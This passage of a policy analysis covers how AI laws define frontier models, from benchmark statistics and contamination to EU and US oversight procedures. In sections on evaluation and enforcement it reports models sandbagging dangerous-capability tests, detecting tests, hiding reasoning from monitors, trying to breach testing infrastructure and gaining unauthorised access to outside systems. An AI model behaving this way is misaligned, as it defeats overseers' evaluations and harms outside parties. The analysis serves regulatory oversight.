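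Tests for some risks are more mature than tests for others. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity benchmarks as quite mature and says several groups are working on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Tests for manipulation are at an early stage. In one, OpenAI's MakeMePay, a model tries to persuade another model to give it money, so the results are at best indirect evidence of its ability to persuade people.

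For loss of control, Vanschoren points to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It shows how long a model could work without help, but not whether the model would stop when told to.

Testing every model for everything would be expensive, so Vanschoren suggests two tiers. All general-purpose models would take inexpensive capability tests and a short screening for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a threshold, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take longer tests for specific risks. This is a sensible way to save money, but the first tier relies on tests for manipulation and loss of control, which Vanschoren considers the two least developed areas of testing.

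Some safety benchmarks may also add little information beyond the capability score. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability. A regulator that used such a benchmark would be measuring capability twice, and the most capable models could appear to be the safest.

A third difficulty is that users can sometimes remove a system's safeguards after it is tested. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well a system resists prompts designed to produce dangerous or illegal responses in 12 categories. Many models fail on more than 10% of the prompts. These results are useful for judging a chatbot as its customers receive it, but much less so for a model with downloadable weights, because users can train away its refusals.

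### Is 44% really above 40%?

Even a valid test gives a slightly different result each time, and near a threshold the difference can change a model's status. For example, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a 40% pass mark for GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions. GPT-4o scored 44%, or 87 correct answers, seven more than the 80 needed to pass.

Statisticians treat the questions as a sample from all the similar questions that someone could have asked. The usual formula for the uncertainty is:

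standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For GPT-4o, this gives √(0.44 × 0.56 / 198), or about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 51%, so the score doesn't show that the rate is above 40%.

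Whether a benchmark result is reliable enough depends on what the regulator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the American standards agency, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Rerunning the test improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy a lot but helps much less with generalized accuracy, because the questions stay the same.

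Suppose that half the variation in GPT-4o's answers comes from some questions being harder than others, and half from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions. The margins would then be:

| Runs of the full test | Margin for these 198 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 3 | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |
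| Unlimited | 0 | 4.9 points |

Hobbhahn and colleagues would average three runs on GPQA-diamond. An average of 44% over three runs would clearly put a model above 40% on those questions, but no number of runs on them would establish that the model would also score above 40% on similar questions.

The AI Act is concerned with what a model can do, and the 198 questions matter only as a sample of that. A legislature could decide that only these questions count, as schools do when they fail a student who scores 39%, even though a different exam paper might have suited the student better. That rule would be simple but would fit the Act badly. The choice of questions also affects the score. NIST tested 22 models and found the chemistry questions particularly hard for them, so a replacement test with more chemistry would probably have lowered their scores.

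NIST also demonstrates a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This method often gives narrower margins of error, but it needs additional assumptions, which a provider could challenge in court.

Margins grow quickly on smaller tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to save money, which would give a margin of about 14 points at a score of 50%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formula also becomes misleading on small tests. If a model solves all 50 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model that solves 95% of such tasks would get a perfect result about once in 13 tests. The formula is still adequate for GPT-4o's 87 correct answers out of 198, since a better method, the Wilson interval, gives nearly the same range.

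An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks but answered individual questions much more consistently on one than on the other. Princeton researchers who studied 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs argue that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy. For a dangerous capability, even occasional success may matter, because an attacker can often keep trying.

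### A fair rule near the line

Police in Germany subtract 3 km/h from a measured speed below 100 km/h before fining a driver, to allow for error in the equipment. A regulator could make a similar allowance for a benchmark. If the legal threshold were a true rate of 40% on GPQA-diamond, any result from 66 to 92 correct answers on a single run would be statistically compatible with that rate. The regulator could announce in advance that a model with 93 or more correct answers counts as above the threshold, and that one with 65 or fewer doesn't. A model in between would take a second test with new questions.

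The second test would need about 590 questions to reduce the margin of error to 4 points, three times as many as GPQA-diamond has. Some models would still be undecided, because distinguishing a true rate of 41% from the threshold would take more than 9,000 questions.

For undecided models, the law needs a default based on the consequences of classification. If classification leads only to notification and further tests, as with a compute threshold used as a first filter, the law should cover the model. If it leads to heavy fines or a ban, the regulator should have to prove that the model is above the line. This rule still has sharp cutoffs at 66 and 93 answers, but crossing one means taking or avoiding another test, which matters far less than gaining or losing the full set of duties.

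The regulator also has to limit how many times a provider can test a model. A model with a true rate of 44% has about a 14% chance of scoring below 40% on any one set of 198 questions. If its provider could take five different sets and submit the lowest score, the chance of submitting a score below 40% would rise to about 52%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting margins of error with results, but a margin of error can't correct for results the provider didn't submit.

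### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can stop working while a law still refers to it. Hobbhahn and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified in the basket they suggested in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

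Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but a regulator can't assume that the errors cancel out. Faulty tests also make saturation harder to notice. If 10% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, a model that didn't cheat could score no higher than 90%. The saturation rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would then never apply unless the regulator lowered the maximum score, as they allow it to do.

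Contamination can greatly inflate a model's score. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces that had appeared before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. Developers often don't report how much their training data overlaps with the tests. A 2024 study found that they had done so for only nine of 30 models.

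Even slight contamination could change a model's status. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, its score is:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that can solve 36% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.36, or about 42%, so it passes a 40% threshold that it would otherwise have missed. A provider disputing its model's legal status might therefore want to prove that the model had memorised answers. The regulator would then need new questions to measure what the model can do.

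### Bringing out a model's real ability

Elicitation means giving a model the prompts, tools and time it needs to show what it can do. Poor elicitation can make a strong model look weak, as when DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens before answering. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives detailed advice on this problem. The Network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States.

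Giving every model the same instructions makes the comparison simple, but the instructions may suit one model better than another. Adjusting them for each model gives a better estimate of what each can do, but some of the difference in scores may then come from the evaluators' effort. The Network recommends always marking answers in the same way and deciding how far to standardise the instructions based on the purpose of the test. For a relative definition such as Article 3(64), there is a strong case for identical instructions. When testing for a dangerous capability, a regulator should adjust the instructions for each model, because a determined attacker would do the same.

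Evaluators who adjust instructions can also end up with wording that works only on the test questions. The Network therefore recommends tuning the instructions on one set of questions and calculating the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

On GPQA-diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score, and the margin of error for a score of 44% would grow from 7 percentage points to between 13 and 15. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A regulator could avoid this by tuning on similar questions from elsewhere and keeping all 198 GPQA-diamond questions for the decision.

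### Reasons to score low

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a legal threshold gives a provider whose model scores just above it a reason to lower the score, either by making the model do worse on the test or by testing it badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers may avoid a model with poor results. They would also forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations.

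Concern for reputation probably discourages providers from deliberately scoring low on mathematics and programming benchmarks. It won't discourage them on biological weapons benchmarks, because ordinary customers don't want that ability and a low score is good publicity. A provider may also lower a dangerous score honestly, by removing the ability from the model, so the regulator has to determine whether the ability has been removed or only hidden.

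A model can score below its true ability on a test. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers instructed leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later reported similar findings. According to the law firm CMS's summary of that work, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had by then found no evidence of models underperforming without being told to.

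That evidence is about a year old, and models have changed since. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and the Network warns that they may then behave differently. Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a test, but those signs may be absent even when it has.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A regulator who reads the reasoning and finds nothing suspicious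 therefore has weaker grounds for trusting a low score than a year ago, although these findings don't show that models are deliberately failing legal tests.

Models can also cheat to score higher. AISI once accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that no model could solve. A model taking the test tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitoring may miss some cases.

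A high score on a clean test is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Unless it cheats, a model needs some ability to solve new and difficult problems, but it can fail for many reasons other than lacking that ability. A regulator should therefore check more carefully before exempting a model because of a low score than before asking for further tests because of a high one.

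### What a sound assessment needs

A fixed protocol is the easiest safeguard against unreliable results. It specifies the questions, instructions, tools, time limits, number of attempts and marking scheme before testing begins. It must also identify the exact version of the model and the company hosting it, because the Network found that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts. Evaluators can then compare results, and a provider can't make five attempts and report only its favourite. The main drawback is that the protocol needs updating, because one written for last year's models may limit how well this year's models perform.

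Private test questions protect against contamination and against training a model to fail. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. Writing good questions takes experts' time, and the questions may leak once an evaluator sends them to a company's servers. Secrecy also makes it harder for a provider to find mistakes in the answer key. A regulator could publish a practice set of similar difficulty so that companies can estimate their status in advance. If a provider appeals, the regulator could let an independent expert inspect the private set.

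Independent repetition catches mistakes and selective reporting. Epoch AI has rerun GPQA-diamond under standard conditions to check the scores that developers publish. Such checks are often difficult. In a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, only four of 24 leading benchmarks came with scripts for replicating their results. A second evaluator also needs access to the model and has to pay for the computation again. Repeating a flawed protocol would reproduce its flaws, so the second evaluator should be free to investigate results that look wrong.

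Experts who probe a model can find abilities that a fixed list of questions might miss. They can follow up on unexpected answers, combine tools and try approaches the test's designers never considered. But few specialists can do this work, and a more skilled team may find something that another missed.

Testing an AI system can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. A law that requires such tests has to allow for the cost of running them safely.

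Trials with people measure how much a model helps someone do a real task, which a benchmark can only suggest. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST includes human testers partly to find effects that nobody anticipated. These trials are slow and need many participants. Even the biology trial with 153 novices was too small to rule out a large effect. A regulator can't wait for a trial before every release, but it could run one occasionally to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do with a model.

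## How do definitions support transparency and safety oversight?

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the European Commission can demand documents about it, test it and order its provider to withdraw it. The three American state laws rely more on what companies publish. Under both approaches, officials need a definition to know whose records to request, and need the records to check whether companies have applied the definition correctly.

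### One model through the EU process

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The company should make this estimate before the main training run and then notify the European Commission within two weeks. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits and an explanation of how the company calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, a company still has to monitor its compute in case later training raises the total above it.

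Under Article 52, the company can contest the classification by presenting arguments with its notification. Training may not have started by then, so the only evidence may be forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

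Timing creates a further difficulty, because the Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If training takes nine months, the company may have to compare its finished model with rivals that will be nine months old by the time its own is released. A model that will be unremarkable at release could therefore count as one of the most advanced.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and lets the company respond. The extra duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company has to notify again if the facts change substantially. A company whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a company whose rebuttal failed, even though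 its model will also fall behind newer ones.

If the Commission rejects this company's arguments, the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so that outsiders can see which models these duties apply to.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to begin with informal talks. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it expects to use formal powers when talks are not enough. Three articles set out the main steps:

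- Article 91 lets it request documents and other information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, in order to check compliance or investigate systemic risks.
- Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. A recital in Springlex's copy of the Act mentions reducing the risks, restricting the model's availability, and withdrawing or recalling it.

When the Commission evaluates a model, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, allows it to ask for the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

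Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The AI Office may struggle to use these powers widely because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

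### The first information requests

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Classifying a model as having systemic risk therefore affected what its provider had to explain.

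Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies, but said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions on four subjects:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
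- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the Commission's form on training data or had not answered informal questions. Having a clear rule helped the regulator in a small way, because anyone can check whether a company has published a form. On security, officials had to ask for explanations because no form can show whether a company protects its models well.

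In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests concerned two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), by late November it was asking for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

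Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The compute threshold doesn't settle this, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), describes this as a structural gap. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

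The Commission's guidelines support Andrš for models that a company later releases, since they treat everything from the start of the main training run as one lifecycle. A model that never leaves the company is a harder case. Recital 97 lifts the duties for purely internal uses, but only if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company would struggle to claim this exemption for a model that had broken into someone else's computers. But until a court rules on this, the AI Office could be unsure whether the Act applies to a model even if it knows the model's compute to two significant digits.

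### Safety frameworks in three US states

The state laws would impose no duties for the imaginary model from the EU example, because its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is well below their threshold of 10^26. For a larger model, California's duties can start earlier than the EU's. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a frontier developer has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so the definition does not require release.

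Under SB 53, large developers, meaning those above the revenue limit, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures unreleased models and uses outside evaluators. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally.

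Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator that wants early warnings needs a broader definition of an incident.

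New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois imposes similar duties and adds annual outside audits, according to Huxiu. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that take the same approach.

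The reasoning behind these laws is that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's approach from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the dilemma that acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed this combination in 2025.

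Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing the law. A law meant to produce evidence produces it only about the companies it covers, but covering many more companies may bring in more reports than officials can read. The study therefore also considers how officials should triage incident information.

### What an outsider needs to check a classification

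Outsiders can check a company's or regulator's claim that a model is below or above a threshold only if they can repeat the calculation or test. The table compares what the EU rules and California's law require. Some of the EU requirements come from the voluntary Code of Practice and bind only companies that have signed it.

| Evidence | EU rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute account | Commission receives it with a notification; AI Office can request it from other providers, with exceptions for open-source models | Not required |
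| Model version | Documentation available to the AI Office | Public report gives the release date and basic facts |
| Test protocol | Documentation available to the AI Office for models with systemic risk | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Elicitation | Signatories of the Code describe it to the AI Office | Not specifically required |
| Item-level results | Signatories give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Not required |

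A developer's account of its training compute has to show which stages it counted. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the original training run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The first figure is below SB 53's threshold, but the law counts both stages, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it. An outsider who saw only the first figure couldn't tell that reinforcement learning had been left out.

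Companies that say they are outside the definition also need to give this account, and the rules are weakest for them. A developer that believes it is below 10^26 operations files nothing in California. In the EU, the AI Office can request the compute figures of most general-purpose models, but providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless their models have systemic risk, which the documentation itself would help to establish.

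The model's version matters because a company may test one version and release another. The company could prove that the two are the same by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. Changing a single parameter would almost certainly produce a different code, and the code reveals nothing useful about the parameters. An evaluator with access to both versions could confirm the match. None of these laws requires companies to publish a hash.

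Choices in the protocol and elicitation can decide the result. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model answers 30% of the questions correctly, refuses 20% and gets the rest wrong. It scores 50% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the evaluator leaves them out. With a threshold of 40%, only OpenAI's method would put the model above it.

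Item-level results show what happened on each question, so an outsider can recalculate the score and its margin of error and find faults that an average hides. For example, a list showing that DeepSeek-R1 had run out of tokens on many questions would have explained its low score at once. A company can publish such a list without revealing the questions by numbering them and recording whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly, refused or ran out of time. For a test on biological weapons, even this list might reveal too much if the numbers were grouped by topic, so only officials should see the details.

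The public therefore gets much less information than it would need to check a classification, while the AI Office can obtain nearly all of that information. Some secrecy is legitimate, since parameter counts are commercially valuable and detailed attack methods are dangerous. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule would suit compute. A company could publish only whether its total exceeds the threshold and give the regulator the full account.

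### Evaluators and auditors

Outside experts can examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing, in which auditors inspect a company's private records and publish conclusions that investors can rely on. They want auditors to check AI developers' claims about safety and security, and to assess the whole company as well as its models.

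They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 is the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less for granted, but aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

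Brundage and colleagues would start with AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

The level of assurance a regulator needs depends on the claim being checked. An AAL-1 audit could repeat a benchmark on a named model. Confirming that a company counted all of a model's training compute would require records of how it used its chips, which AAL-2 is more likely to provide. Confirming that the company has no other model above the threshold is harder still, because auditors would have to rule out a hidden training run. Audit findings would also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a model has been trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would lapse when its developer resumed training.

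Auditors who depend on a developer for income have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, would standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. In July 2026 the AI Office presented its own proposal to experts from 19 organisations. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the Office's plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from a provider's management, money and operations. The participants mostly liked it but raised questions about how to score financial and managerial independence.

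When the Commission appoints experts for its own evaluations, separate rules require it to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't make such contracts an automatic bar, so the Commission can use its judgement. A strict reading could exclude much of the available talent, because many evaluators learned to test leading models by working with the companies that make them.

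Qualified evaluators also need access, which companies often control. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later the company's chief executive committed it to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions were the company's to make, whereas an evaluation under Article 92 doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

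### Do clear definitions improve oversight?

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies still partly define. The Code of Practice requires companies to justify the risks they accept, but gives them much freedom over the criteria and what counts as a good enough justification. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. California's law has the same weakness, since large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain in their frameworks when they consider a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report.

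A related worry is whether regulators can verify compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An open letter that Uuk summarises makes a similar point about the EU, where the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want officials to be able to verify compute and evaluation results themselves.

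Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, such as how to count refusals. Developers would have to record each decision and the principle behind it, but could still decide as they wished. This would make developers easier to compare and unusual choices easier to challenge. Recording decisions wouldn't be enough for a test that determines legal status. The regulator has to choose the method for such a test itself, because otherwise two developers could get different results for the same model.

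The objection is much stronger against what the duties require than against the definition of who has them. OpenAI can choose how to weigh a loss of monitorability, but the EU sets the compute threshold. A clear definition at least settles which companies have to answer the regulator's questions, even if the regulator hasn't yet decided what counts as a good answer.

A sharp threshold can also encourage companies to do the minimum. A developer might stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the American laws, or publish a framework that contains every required heading and few firm promises. SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks because it holds companies to what they write, so an ambitious promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

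A vague definition wouldn't remove the incentive, since a reluctant company could interpret it narrowly and argue about it for years. With a clear minimum, officials can at least see who has fallen short, as they did with the missing training-data forms. The EU can also designate a model just below its threshold, which gives companies less reason to stop there. The remedy for weak frameworks is to specify more of their content. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the first version of these laws, but it weakens as officials collect frameworks and learn which promises they can check.

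The last objection is that publishing a test helps companies train their models to pass it, or to fail it if a high score brings extra duties. If a regulator published 100 questions about pathogens, a developer could remove only the knowledge needed to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent where feasible and the criteria to be protected from gaming, which suggests publishing the method but withholding the questions.

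Companies would then have to trust that the regulator hadn't changed the questions to catch a particular model. Here too, the regulator could publish a hash of the full question set before testing anyone, then release the questions once it had replaced them. Every company could then check that it had taken the same test as its competitors. Questions too dangerous to release would have to go to an independent expert instead.

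## Who should update the definitions, and can countries share them?

Training methods improve and benchmarks become less useful over time, so somebody has to revise a definition after the law containing it takes effect. The table compares five ways to make these revisions.

| Method | Who decides | How long it takes | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature | Months with strong political support, otherwise years | Lack of a majority, or a veto in the United States |
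| US agency rule | An agency, under a power from the legislature | Several months to several years | White House review, lawsuits, a change of president |
| EU delegated act | The European Commission | Drafting time plus three to six months | An objection from the European Parliament or the Council |
| SB 53 annual review | California's Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | Up to a year for a recommendation, then a new bill | The legislature can ignore the advice |
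| Six-month review proposed to the Joint Research Centre | The Commission, if it adopts the idea | Six months for each review | A new threshold would still need a delegated act |

Statutes are not always the slowest of these. New York replaced its definition of a frontier model in March 2026, about three months after the governor signed the original law. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a statute that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But a technical correction to a compute figure may never get as much political attention as these changes did.

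California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations under SB 53 by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria are sensible, but the department can't change the definitions itself. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can change them.

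A six-month review would suit benchmarks, since some saturate within a year or two. If every review also changed a legal threshold, the Parliament and the Council could still be examining one change when the next was due. Six-month reviews are therefore more practical for replacing old tests in the Commission's guidelines than for changing the threshold.

### Why the EU threshold is still 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art", and lets it add benchmarks and indicators. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it brings more companies above the threshold.

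The Commission makes such changes through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power granted by statute. The current procedure is set out in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July statute published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. The Commission sends the act to the Parliament and the Council, and either can object within three months or extend the period by another three. They can accept or reject the act but not rewrite it. The act can take effect sooner if both agree early. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but this would not affect acts already in force.

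Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, by the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September, but preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. When it proposed the omnibus in November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it had missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025).

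In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same internal list gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

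The omnibus then rewrote parts of the procedure for delegated acts but did not change Article 51. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, and no delegated act appears to have changed the figure since. The threshold has therefore stayed the same for more than sixteen months since the Commission planned that briefing, while an entire statute passed in about half that time. The procedure can't explain the delay, because the Commission could have started it at any point.

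Raising the threshold has also become politically harder. The open letter on EU enforcement that Uuk summarises argues that systemic risk shifted dramatically in 2026, as the latest models gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities. Doing so in the same year would look like a retreat, even if it exempted only models much weaker than those that caused the alarm.

### What the scientific panel can do

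The EU now has a body that can look for dangerous models below the threshold. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose subjects include model classification and evaluation methods, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia.

The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office that can lead the Commission to designate a model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. It can't classify a model or change the threshold itself, but its advice would make it harder for the Commission to keep an obviously outdated one.

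Its work so far has gone beyond classification. The European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss recursive self-improvement, the difficulty of monitoring models, and incidents in which companies lost control of models. All three could matter for a definition because none depends directly on how much compute a developer used in training.

### American agencies and the courts

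A US agency that wants to change a definition usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and publish the final rule. The rule takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations* estimates that the steps up to the final rule take from several months to several years. If the rule is economically important, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months.

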